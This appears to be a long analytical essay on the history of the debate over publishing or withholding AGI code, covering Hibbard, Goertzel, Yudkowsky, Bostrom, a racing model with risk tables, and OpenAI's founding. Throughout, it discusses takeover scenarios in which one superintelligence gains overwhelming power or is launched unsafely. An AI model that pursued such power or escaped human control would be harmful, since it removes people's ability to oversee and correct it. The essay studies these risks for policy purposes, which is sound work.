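In a 2003 critique, Hibbard called for a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, much as they regulate cars and household chemicals, with an agency to monitor development. *Open Source AI*, his paper for the first AGI conference in 2008, added a demand that the code be published. People constantly rely on experts to act for them, he argued, and those experts can serve themselves instead. The usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. In his view, the designers of a superhuman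 AI, and those who pay for it, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everybody. The law doesn't recognise this, so they may feel no duty to anyone, and the temptation to serve themselves will be intense. Hibbard wanted law and public opinion to treat them as humanity's agents, and he wanted the public to be able to read the design.

Publication shows people the code, but not who will launch it or whether the machine is running the published version. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard gave the example of Volkswagen, whose emissions software, protected by trade secrecy, did not do what the company claimed. But researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. They would have needed those measurements even if the company had published its source code, because publication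 would not have proved what was installed in the cars. Similarly, checking an AI project would require someone with the right to enter the data centre, and that inspector could do the job without the code being public. Hibbard's argument is therefore much stronger for outside scrutiny than for giving everybody a copy of the code.

### Many readers, many copies

Hibbard also wanted readers to look for mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that would provably stay friendly as it rewrote itself. Shane Legg had argued, with a proof, that nobody can establish in advance what an AI will manage to do in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove something about the AI's intentions. Hibbard thought this reply failed because an AI's intentions exist in physical machinery, so a proof that they will last is also a proof about the physical world.

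This rules out an unconditional guarantee, but not a proof that assumes the hardware works, like the one for seL4. Hibbard pointed out that mathematical proofs often contain errors that other people find after publication, and that somebody has to check that the program meets the proof's conditions. With or without a proof, he wanted as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design.

Linus's law, named after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, is the claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The history of open software supports a modest version of it. Open projects get criticism that closed ones rarely get, but only if people read the code. The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014, although much of the web depended on that code.

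A more serious problem, which the LessWrong critic of open-source AGI had raised in 2010, is that anyone who can check the code can also launch it. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post responding to the founding of OpenAI. He imagined a Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Good works out the basic principles and puts his results on the internet, but holds off on building a superintelligence until he has done the safety work. In the meantime, Dr. Amoral downloads the results and uses them to start one.

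Linus's law assumes that people can repair a program after it fails. Somebody who runs a faulty word processor before the correction arrives may lose a document, but the correction still helps everyone else. If an AGI takes over the world on its first run, a correction will come too late. Alexander's reply therefore works against publishing a nearly finished AGI in a world with hard takeoffs. It works much less well against publishing early work that would not yet do much if someone ran it, and he granted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted much the same argument about hard takeoff in a message that Simon Willison later quoted on his blog, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

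In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna proposed sharing papers and data, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from them, but keeping back the full code for an AGI. She would still publish the code for the objective function, which defines what the system is trying to maximise, so that people could judge whether the aim represented society's values. The code that does the maximising would stay private. This division suits a hand-written program, but the objective reveals less about a system that learns its behaviour, since the trained system may end up pursuing something else.

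### How Goertzel came to open his design

Funding and workload problems kept Novamente closed in 2002, but Goertzel wrote that "a sufficient infusion of dollars" could quite likely persuade his team to open the project.

The money did not come. In December 2004 the nonprofit side of Novamente, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, tried to raise $80,000 for one milestone, a version of Novamente that would control a body in a simulated world and talk to others there. In the announcement, which Goertzel forwarded to SL4, the institute also promised a series of books in 2005 that would describe the design in great detail. The once-confidential manuscript had grown into three books, and Goertzel had six of 29 chapters left to revise. So he was already willing to publish the ideas, but the appeal did not offer to release the code.

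In 2008 Goertzel co-founded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that, he notes, builds on much older work and code. The Singularity Institute, where he had become director of research in early 2007, sponsored the project even though it had given up on publishing its own AI and Yudkowsky had said that Goertzel's success would kill everyone.

By 2012 Goertzel was defending openness on safety grounds. He and Pitt set out the argument in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (*Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2012), though they called their preference intuitive and did not claim to have proved it. They distrusted self-appointed elites claiming to know what is best for everyone, even if the elites were "genuine saints", and they thought outside theorists could find flaws in a published design that a closed team would miss. They also doubted that locking up an AGI would keep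 it from malevolent people, because someone might subvert the group's leaders or take the work by force, or a member might defect for power or money, or after a quarrel. MichaelGR had feared much the same things but concluded that projects needed better security.

Goertzel and Pitt took seriously the risk that terrorists might copy an open project. But they observed that terrorists make little use of the large amount of dangerous knowledge that is already public. People who join such groups can't usually turn published science into working machinery. This is much less reassuring about a finished program than about a design, because the program's designers have already done the difficult part.

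Their list of methods includes making the early stages of self-improvement slow, with a great deal of human involvement, and teaching the AI ethics in a way that suits its stage of development. An open project can do both with its own copy, but it can't make people who download the code do either. Yudkowsky had the same problem with the precautions he planned for Aicore in 1999. The ninth method on the list is to develop advanced AGI sooner, before better technical infrastructure lets people who care less about ethics build one by brute force.

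### Who would enforce safety?

Hibbard expected open code to improve the politics of AI too. He thought that if the public could see the design, people would know that they and the experts they trusted had a part in the decision, and the debate would become more cooperative. His evidence came from Vis5D, a visualisation program he had made open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and its users surprised him with their generosity, while a proprietary system in his department bred mistrust. He rightly called this evidence anecdotal. Vis5D offered nothing to people who wanted power over others, so his experience with it is weak evidence of how such people would use an AGI.

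He made a stronger point when he asked how the institute meant to enforce its own ideas. It held that people must design AI under strict constraints to avoid disaster, but he thought its leader had shown contempt for politics and public opinion. "How are these constraints to be enforced if not by the force of government?" he asked. He also asked whether the institute intended to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react and before better-funded competitors had finished.

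In Yudkowsky's scenario, a single seed AI would have almost complete physical power, so a friendly one built first could probably stop the others. The plan is coherent, but it would let a few unelected programmers decide for everyone, which was what Hibbard objected to. It also gives the institute no influence if someone else builds one first, and guarding its own code would not help with that. Hibbard's challenge seems to succeed, because a private group without government support has to either build the AI first or persuade its rivals.

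Hibbard's own plan also needed a lot from governments. He admitted that open code might help "malicious and incompetent people" build harmful AIs, but thought benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that good AIs should then keep the bad ones in check. He expected progress to be gradual up to human level, giving the public time to get used to voice interfaces and household robots. He thought years or decades might then pass before any explosive increase in intelligence, because a mind has to learn from the world. In that time, democratic governments could use their greater resources to win a race based on an open design. Bostrom analysed how openness affects such races in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). Hibbard's plan fails if takeoff is hard, because governments would not have that time.

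Goertzel and Pitt agreed with Hibbard about openness but had far less faith in governments. They doubted that a ban on AGI would work either before or after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would convince politicians and the public that human-level AI was close. Before it, nobody could say where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise suitable tests and reached no definite conclusion. After it, the benefits of AGI would be too obvious, and countries that carried on would gain an advantage over those that stopped. A secret software project would also be harder for other countries to detect than a nuclear test.

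The obstacles to a ban would also hamper any other rule about who may run an AGI, which is a problem for the case for openness. Hibbard could accept that careless people would have the code because he expected governments to stop them, but if Goertzel and Pitt were right, nobody would stop them.

Hibbard also rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets. An elite that holds nuclear weapons has good reasons not to use them, since they can only kill and destroy. An elite with a superintelligent AI could use it selfishly without wrecking the economy, would grow stronger by doing so, and could prevent anyone else from building one. This is a good reason to fear a secret monopoly on AI more than a secret bomb, but it doesn't make wide distribution safe. Alexander's version of the comparison includes the danger of accidents, which Hibbard left out. He imagined well-meaning people who are so afraid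 of one country monopolising the atomic bomb that they invent another kind, which anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, and send the instructions to every household. If a builder makes a mistake, the bomb usually destroys half the planet.

### The petition for transparent AI

The two sides argued about this directly in March 2016, after *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, called for AI development to be as open as possible. Hibbard, Goertzel and MIT student Nick Baladis conceived the accompanying petition, *Transparent AI*. iCog Labs, an Ethiopian AI firm that worked with Goertzel, helped create it.

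Besides the search for errors, the article makes three arguments that the earlier papers omitted or barely mentioned. Companies use AI to model their users and persuade them to buy things or support candidates, and an AI that speaks as well as a person could hide such persuasion in conversation. People can resist it only if they know about it. Public knowledge of military AI could create pressure for treaties like those on biological and chemical weapons. People in poor countries could adapt open technology to local needs without waiting for a corporation to find a way to profit there. These arguments are reasonable, but the first two require openness about what AI is used for, which a company can disclose without publishing its code.

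Krakovna raised this distinction almost at once, in Hibbard's discussion thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She thought it very important to be open about what AI is for and how it works, but thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if the code had bugs that could do harm in the hands of laypeople. One of the article's authors had already told the group that transparency would probably depend on scale, perhaps with monitoring or inspection based on a project's computing power. That view is quite close to Krakovna's, and to the idea of an inspector in the data centre.

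Hibbard replied to Alexander that only a few institutions would have enough computing power for the first human-level AI, and that the winner would already be using it fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden jump. He added that an AI also needs knowledge, which it can gain only by interacting with the world. Dr. Amoral's secret project would therefore be hard to hide, and governments under public pressure could stop it. Hibbard also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good really was good.

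This last question is a fair criticism, because Alexander had defined his doctor as trustworthy. The rest of the reply creates a problem for Hibbard. If only a few large institutions can run the code, they are the same wealthy organisations he had distrusted since 2003, and publication gives them everyone's best ideas for free. The public can read the code but still has no AI of its own. Hibbard accepted that limit, since he expected a few large AIs to shape the world and wanted openness mainly so that people could oversee them. But that oversight depends on his "overwhelming public opinion", which a petition could at most begin to build.

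Hibbard later made a related argument in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. He quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who thought that data protected a company from competitors better than algorithms did, and that a better algorithm gave a competitor a lead of only a year or so. Bad actors would therefore gain little from published algorithms, and they would expose themselves when they gathered data. This argument works for source code alone but not for a trained model, because the developers have already gathered the data and trained the model on it before anyone copies the file.

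Goertzel gave the most careful defence of openness in *Transparent AGI* (2016), on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben. He conceded that any *given* AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group, but argued that the choice between open and closed development also affects which AGI gets built. He suspected that a varied community with no single commercial aim would build a more robust and beneficial one. A small elite team could still take the open code and perfect its own version. He found secrecy more reasonable if AGI depends on one simple trick. If it instead takes many components developed over many years, he argued, companies will leak it through staff turnover anyway. He said neither side had a "knockout argument".

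His point changes the earlier arithmetic about many holders of the code, in which fifty independent holders who each have a 5% chance of launching are about eighteen times as dangerous as one. If openness halves the chance that a launch is disastrous, it makes up for going from one holder to two, but nowhere near fifty. That calculation assumes that the single holder would probably wait. If the holder is instead a company that is certain to launch, extra holders can't make a launch any likelier, and if all the copies share the same flaws, any improvement that openness brings lowers the overall risk. So openness looks reckless compared with a patient team, but fairly sensible compared with a company in a hurry. The advantage shrinks if people alter their copies, since each altered version may have a new fatal flaw.

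### Sharing as a sign of good faith

A commenter on LessWrong thought open code would also help people decide whom to trust. Well-meaning projects want to find one another and cooperate so that they reach AGI first. Anyone can claim good intentions, but sharing valuable code is harder to fake because it means giving something up. A project that keeps its work secret marks itself as selfish and loses the technical help that the sharers give each other. Selfish people would still get some free code, but the commenter thought they would be worse off overall. According to a similar comment, governments get to see Microsoft's source code because the company's private assurances are not enough.

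For such a signal to work, a selfish project must lose more by sharing than it gains from being trusted, and a good project must lose less than it gains. A company that wants a monopoly may well lose that much, because publishing everything would destroy its plan. But it can instead publish just the parts that competitors could easily replace. By 2016 Google, Facebook and Microsoft had all released AI software, and nobody could infer from these releases what they would do with an AGI.

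Sharing code is an even worse signal of whether someone is careful. Someone who sees no danger in AGI will share the code readily, while someone who thinks publication could kill everybody will keep it secret and so look selfish. Another participant in the discussion was more afraid of good people who make mistakes than of bad people, and sharing code does not help identify people who make such mistakes. Microsoft's case is also a better example of inspection than of open source, because Microsoft showed governments its code without publishing it.

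The same advocate also argued that if the owners of an open project become abusive, its programmers can take the code and start an ethical version. Developers had recently created LibreOffice this way because they feared what Oracle would do with OpenOffice. An opponent replied that such a fork helps people who need good software for themselves, but doesn't protect them from attacks by somebody else's software. The advocate answered that people can defend themselves against a bad AI by having a good one of their own.

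Whether it is depends on the balance between them. The opponent listed four conditions for openness to protect people from a disreputable organisation that gets ahead, and gave each a probability:

- No AI reaches a point where it suddenly races ahead (0.4).
- No bad organisation combines the shared code with secret improvements (0.2).
- Competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power at every stage (0.05).
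- An AI can't gain power by giving up the stability of its goals (0.5).

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.2%. The advocate expected some organisations to keep their code secret, which makes the second condition even less likely. The advocate still thought that sharing would reduce the imbalance, and openness could help somewhat without meeting every condition. But in a hard takeoff, it is difficult to see how a slightly weaker AI would help its owner for long.

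### Is secrecy just obscurity?

Other critics called the policy "security through obscurity", engineers' term for a defence that works only while attackers don't understand it. A good defence holds up even against attackers who have studied its design, and publishing the design lets honest experts find its weaknesses. A defender of secrecy answered that the criticism applies when a group uses its own secret method instead of an available, well-tested public one. No tested method existed for AGI. The closest precedent was the great military powers' effort to restrict certain technical knowledge during and after the Second World War. For decades, American firms needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc.

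A simpler answer is that the AI's code is the thing being protected, and a project can keep it secret while using public, well-tested encryption. The objection therefore applies to secrecy about safety methods but not to secrecy about a working AGI. If only the inventors have examined the method meant to keep an AI friendly, it deserves about as much confidence as a cipher that only its inventors have tried to break. This supports publishing as much safety theory as possible, provided the theory doesn't also explain how to build the AI.

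Some people doubted that secrecy was possible. The commenter who made the signalling argument estimated that inductive inference, the prediction of what comes next from what came before, was about 80% of the technical problem of machine intelligence. The commenter argued that every phone would need it to guess what its user was typing and to compress data, so keeping it secret was "just a fantasy". This was a good guess, since today's language models learn largely by predicting text and the basic method is public. But the few who have a powerful system built with that method can still try to guard the file that contains it.

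### Insiders who might talk

Secrecy also depends on everyone inside a project staying quiet. *Snowdenizing UFAI* (2013), a LessWrong post, proposed using this against dangerous projects. (UFAI is unfriendly AI, and Edward Snowden had exposed American surveillance programmes that year.) AGI researchers would publicly promise to fight unsafe development in any way they could, including by revealing the risks to the public. The main hope was that fear of leaks would slow such projects down. Managers who can't trust their staff reject good candidates and impose tiresome rules, such as the intelligence agencies' requirement after Snowden that two people work together on sensitive files.

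Commenters quickly pointed out that a secretive employer could use a list of likely whistleblowers to avoid hiring them, which would leave the dangerous project with fewer people who cared about safety. The post's defenders answered that this wouldn't matter if nearly all the best researchers held the same view, since the project could not do without them. But the sceptics saw no way to get so many to sign, and in wartime the Manhattan Project had little trouble recruiting brilliant physicists with strong consciences.

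Leakers are also rare. One commenter estimated that five million Americans had high security clearances and had produced perhaps 10 to 20 leaks on ethical grounds in two decades. At the higher figure, a project with a thousand people would have about a 0.2% chance of a leak in ten years. That estimate is probably far too low for an AGI project whose own staff think it might kill everybody, because most people with clearances never see anything that shocks them. Still, nobody should rely on a leak as the only check.

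A leak might also make things worse. Once the public knew about a government AGI project, the government might hide it better and speed it up because it had lost part of its lead. If the leaker released technical documents, other builders could use them, spreading the technology the leaker meant to stop. A careful insider could reduce this second danger by revealing only that the project exists and which safety tests it has failed. But officials can deny an unsupported claim, and the documents that would prove it may be unsafe to publish. Insiders at careful projects might also leak, because they sincerely believe that a safe AI is dangerous or that everybody deserves a copy.

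The pledge therefore seems unlikely to stop a determined government, though a shared belief that researchers should speak up might still slow a project that depends on a few of them. One commenter, who would never have the technical skill to work on AGI, suggested that people like him promise money to anyone who suffered for exposing a dangerous project. Employers couldn't use a list of these signatories to screen out applicants, because the signatories wouldn't be applying for the jobs.

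## Does sharing make a race more dangerous?

A leak gives another group the code and brings a competitor closer to the leader. A careful team with a narrow lead may then have to choose between completing its safety work and finishing first. From 2008, some of the people who had argued over whom to trust with the code began asking how long a leading project would stay ahead, and what its rivals would do if they thought they could catch up.

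### Would improvements leak to rivals?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes a statement that Yudkowsky expected a local hard takeoff, in which a single AI leaves everything else far behind. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

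Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team first publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had seen very early that people could use computers to build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If that is also true of AI, a project that works in isolation will fall behind.

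Hanson then listed what widens or narrows the best competitor's lead. Leaks narrow it because rivals copy whatever works, and common standards help them use what they copy. The first form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every alternative, while the winners in farming and industry dominated far less. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, which he saw as a good sign. He argued that anyone worried about one competitor dominating should want more leaks, more shared standards, and more firms owning shares in one another.

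Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered but expected an AI's improvements to stay where they were made. The designs he had seen at AGI conferences differed so much that he could hardly imagine any two exchanging what they had learned. Programmers could get raw data from elsewhere, but not ready-made knowledge that their own AI could use. He thought improvements to source code would also be hard to share, since an AI can change its own code much more easily than sell the change to an AI that works differently. A major insight, such as a new general algorithm, might be worth selling. But an AI able to understand and install one could already do AI research, so this trade would matter only if many AIs reached that level before any took off.

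Hanson replied a few days later that if AIs have such trouble sharing, anything that makes sharing easier is valuable, and groups of AIs that do share should beat those that don't. His view fits today's laboratories fairly well, because they build neural networks in broadly similar ways and can often use one another's published methods.

Yudkowsky's argument applies only to improvements that move between different programs. A thief who copies the whole program has no compatibility problem, since the copy includes all the improvements. So if Yudkowsky was right, a leader could be fairly safe from ordinary leaks and still lose the entire lead in one theft. That would make guarding the complete program more important than guarding each idea in it.

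### The racing model

Hanson welcomed narrow leads because they make domination less likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what a narrow lead might do to safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first AI under these rules:

- Each of the n teams has a capability c. This is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and one team's capability has no bearing on another's.
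- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the teams' enmity towards one another.

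Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team gains one point by abandoning all precautions. If µ is 10, that point will rarely be enough to beat a more able rival, but if µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

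Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium under three states of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** All teams choose the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, no cut is worthwhile and every team chooses total safety.

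**When each team knows only its own capability**, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks, but they lose to stronger ones, so a risky AI gets built only when every team is weak.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will hold back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or total safety if its lead is larger than e.

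Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows either team's capability, both choose total safety because µ equals en, and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability (s = x/2). A team with a capability of 0.5 then accepts a 75% chance of disaster if it wins, while one with 1.6 accepts 20%. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk is 1/3. If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. With capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, the lead is only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. The average risk in this case is 5/12, or about 42%.

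The same formulas give these risks for other cases with µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The percentages come from invented payoffs, so only the comparisons between them mean much. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and extra teams usually raise it. The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has more reason to take risks.

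Knowing everyone's capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own. When both µ and e are 0.5, two teams face a 67% risk if they know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. When ability matters a great deal, the order reverses. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is about 10% if both capabilities are known and just over 1% if they are private, because two teams are close to each other more often than both are very weak. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private. The risk falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

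Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which nobody knows anything. Organisations knew their own staff and resources, but nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That ignorance decreases as systems improve and laboratories publish test results, and the teams can't choose to restore it.

### Knowing about a rival's code and having it

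The model varies what teams know about one another, but each team gets its capability independently in all three cases. The finding that information increases the risk is therefore evidence about announcements, such as a laboratory reporting a test score. Publishing a program gives other teams capability, which the model doesn't cover, so people who cite the finding against open source need a further argument.

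Part of the answer comes from the formula for public capabilities, in which the leader's safety level is its lead, Δ, divided by e. Publishing the leader's code would probably shrink Δ and so make the leader less safe. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, so the risk is 40%. If publication cuts the lead to 0.2 and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 80%.

But publication may also change e, the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust by sharing technologies and discoveries, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. If sharing cuts enmity to a third, then Δ/e is back at 0.6 and the risk is 40% again. By this reckoning, sharing code helps only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Nobody has measured either effect. A rival company could probably use the code at once, while its managers and investors might take years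 to trust the giver, so I expect the lead to shrink first.

When the teams are exactly level, the formula has a strange result: any enmity at all reduces safety to zero, because each team can always win by being slightly more reckless than the other. Real teams that were nearly indifferent to who won would presumably talk to each other first. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams reach agreements, and warned that keeping capabilities secret could make this harder.

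The model also leaves out the careless researcher whom Yudkowsky feared. Every team understands the danger and estimates it correctly, so the unilateralist's curse does not arise. These sensible teams still cause disasters because each would rather take a risk than lose the race. Teaching them about AI safety would not help much, since they already understand the danger.

### Which kinds of openness help?

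Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers what would happen if developers released their code and ideas as soon as they could, then looks separately at each thing they might share.

In the short term, Bostrom favoured nearly all sharing. One exception was code for autonomous weapons, which nobody he knew of wanted to release. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so giving it away lets more people use it, though he expected the benefit to be small because so much was already public. Over a period long enough for new research, a rule forcing every company to publish might reduce investment, since competitors could copy the results. Some incentive would remain, because copying takes time, companies can sell services for free software, and good researchers like employers who let them publish. A single laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed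 up progress, and Bostrom thought faster progress would do more good than harm in the short and medium term.

He separated two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get its owners to use it for the common good.

Sharing source code and science worried him most. If everybody has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A project that is a year ahead can wait, but one that is two months ahead would lose its place by waiting. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With enough competitors close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

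Bostrom saw it as an advantage of openness that a small group would be less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But openness also makes a *singleton* less likely. This is his term for a world in which one decision-making body, controlled by many people or only a few, has solved the major problems of global coordination. He thought humanity might need a singleton if some future technology made attack much easier than defence, because with many independent powers, somebody would eventually use it. On balance, the political effects of openness seemed to him bad for human survival, despite offering some protection from monopoly.

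He acknowledged that people who care mainly about those alive today might prefer the closer race. If a future civilisation is enormously rich, getting a share of its wealth matters far more to a person than how large that share is, and an open race probably gives more people a share. Faster progress would also mean that more people alive today live long enough to benefit. Much of the disagreement over openness could therefore persist even if everyone agreed about its effects.

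A simple calculation in Bostrom's notes shows how openness could help a "guy in a garage". Suppose that building an AI takes several key ideas, that every researcher finds them at the same steady rate, and that a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding any particular idea in the time available. A group of ten then has about a 9.5% chance. If one idea is missing, the group is nearly ten times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If three are missing and everybody works in secret, it is nearly 900 times as likely. Publishing two of the three therefore cuts the group's advantage from nearly 900 times to nearly ten. This holds only if ideas are the obstacle. If the obstacle is computing power, openness favours governments and companies that can already pay for it.

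Bostrom thought sharing **data** raised similar issues to sharing code, as well as privacy concerns. He expected many data sets to be useful for only one application, so researchers developing new methods could easily use others instead. That is less reassuring for systems that learn general abilities from huge collections of text. Once the algorithms are public, data is one of the few advantages a leader still has, so releasing it too would make the race even closer.

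Safety techniques were the easiest case, and he wanted developers to share them as long as doing so revealed little else. Builders usually notice when an AI can't do something, but they can fool themselves about its safety for longer, so outside critics have more to contribute to safety work. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on something that benefits everyone. But most safety research was already open, so publishing everything might mainly speed up other AI research.

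Openness about AI capabilities was harder to judge, and Bostrom left its overall effect undecided. If people know what AI can do and how fast it is improving, they can prepare for it, and a government can see when to take over a project. But the racing model implies that sharing this information can also encourage competitors to cut corners, even when it doesn't reveal how to build the AI.

Bostrom thought developers should generally disclose their goals, their values and how they govern themselves. A project with attractive aims gains support by revealing them, and a competitor who expects to benefit from its success has less reason to hurry. He also suggested joint research, pledges of cooperation, and competitors owning shares in one another, which Hanson had listed in 2008. In the racing model, all of these reduce e, the enmity between teams, without necessarily shrinking the leader's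 lead, so they look safer than giving away code.

Timing complicates the advice about code. If dangerous AI is decades away, anything a laboratory publishes now will have spread by then, so it may be able to publish early and stop later. But Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the best reasons to be open. A laboratory may also find it harder to go from open to closed than from closed to open, in which case starting closed keeps more options available.

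### OpenAI's founders and their critics

These were practical questions by the time Bostrom's paper appeared. In December 2015, prominent people in Silicon Valley had announced OpenAI. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their plans to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview quoted in the Slate Star Codex post on open AI. Musk said they had considered whether the world should have many AIs or a few, and thought many was probably better. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, instead of there being "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said anybody would be able to use it.

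Levy asked whether sharing AI would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He said that if a Dr. Evil had the only powerful AI, nothing could counteract it. He also said people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. A secretive company could therefore add its own improvements to everything OpenAI released and share nothing in return.

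Altman's answer assumes that the many AIs are independent enough to check one another. Bostrom argued that openness might undermine that independence, because laboratories that start from the same code are likely to build similar AIs, which may all have the same flaw. He also did not think that a balance of power among AIs would necessarily protect people, since competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them.

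Scott Alexander objected to the question about Dr. Evil because he would count it as a victory if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could reliably control the first superintelligence. He thought carelessness was the likelier danger, so he had his careful Dr. Good compete with a hasty Dr. Amoral rather than a villain. Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight", so Alexander had hoped the fight would be unfair, with the best researchers joining Dr. Good, but open source removes that advantage.

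Under the racing model's scoring rule, if Dr. Good always chooses s = 1 and Dr. Amoral always chooses s = 0, Dr. Good wins only if he is more than one point more capable. When the two draw their capabilities independently, his chance of winning is one in eight with µ = 2 and about 40% with µ = 10. If he publishes everything and they become equally capable, his chance is zero. Alexander's argument is sound, but even with secrecy, Dr. Good has a good chance only if he starts well ahead. If Dr. Amoral leads, Dr. Good may have little to lose by publishing, and might gain if outsiders can persuade Dr. Amoral to run some tests.

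Alexander also doubted that openness was the best protection against monopoly. Governments already break up or regulate companies that become too powerful, and he expected the American government to notice long before a company's AI could overpower it. If an AI could become that strong before anyone noticed, takeoff would be fast, and he thought people would have little time to benefit from having their own AIs. This is a good objection to openness as a remedy for a sudden seizure of power, but it is less convincing for slower kinds of influence, because a company that gains power over many years can also gain influence over the officials meant to restrain it.

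By the end, he was more confident that OpenAI's founders were desperate than that they were wrong. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying, with several teams moving too fast for any careful one to keep up. He thought OpenAI might be a gamble by someone like Dr. Good, who hoped to get ahead with help from academics and open-source programmers. He hoped the founders would at least have a way to decide which results to withhold.

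In 2016 Sutskever wrote the email about becoming less open, which became public in March 2024. He warned that if there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He therefore feared a rich or powerful builder more than a lone programmer. This danger is narrower than the one in the early mailing-list debates, but the builders he feared would also need OpenAI's code least.

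He took the "Open" in the company's name as a promise that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science". That promise is much less ambitious than what Altman had told Levy, since the public can benefit from an AI without ever having a copy of it. He still thought sharing everything was definitely right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, which matches Bostrom's observation that researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

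The plan to start open and close later has the weakness Bostrom described. Rivals have no reason to slow down in expectation of a share if they think the laboratory will stop sharing before the most valuable work. The laboratory must also know when to stop, which is difficult if a hard takeoff comes with little warning. By then it has hired people partly by offering them the freedom to publish, and some may object or leave when it withdraws the offer. Still, if Sutskever was right about takeoff, these problems would be smaller than those of publishing a nearly finished AI. OpenAI did later start to withhold some of its models.

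### Could better security speed up the race?
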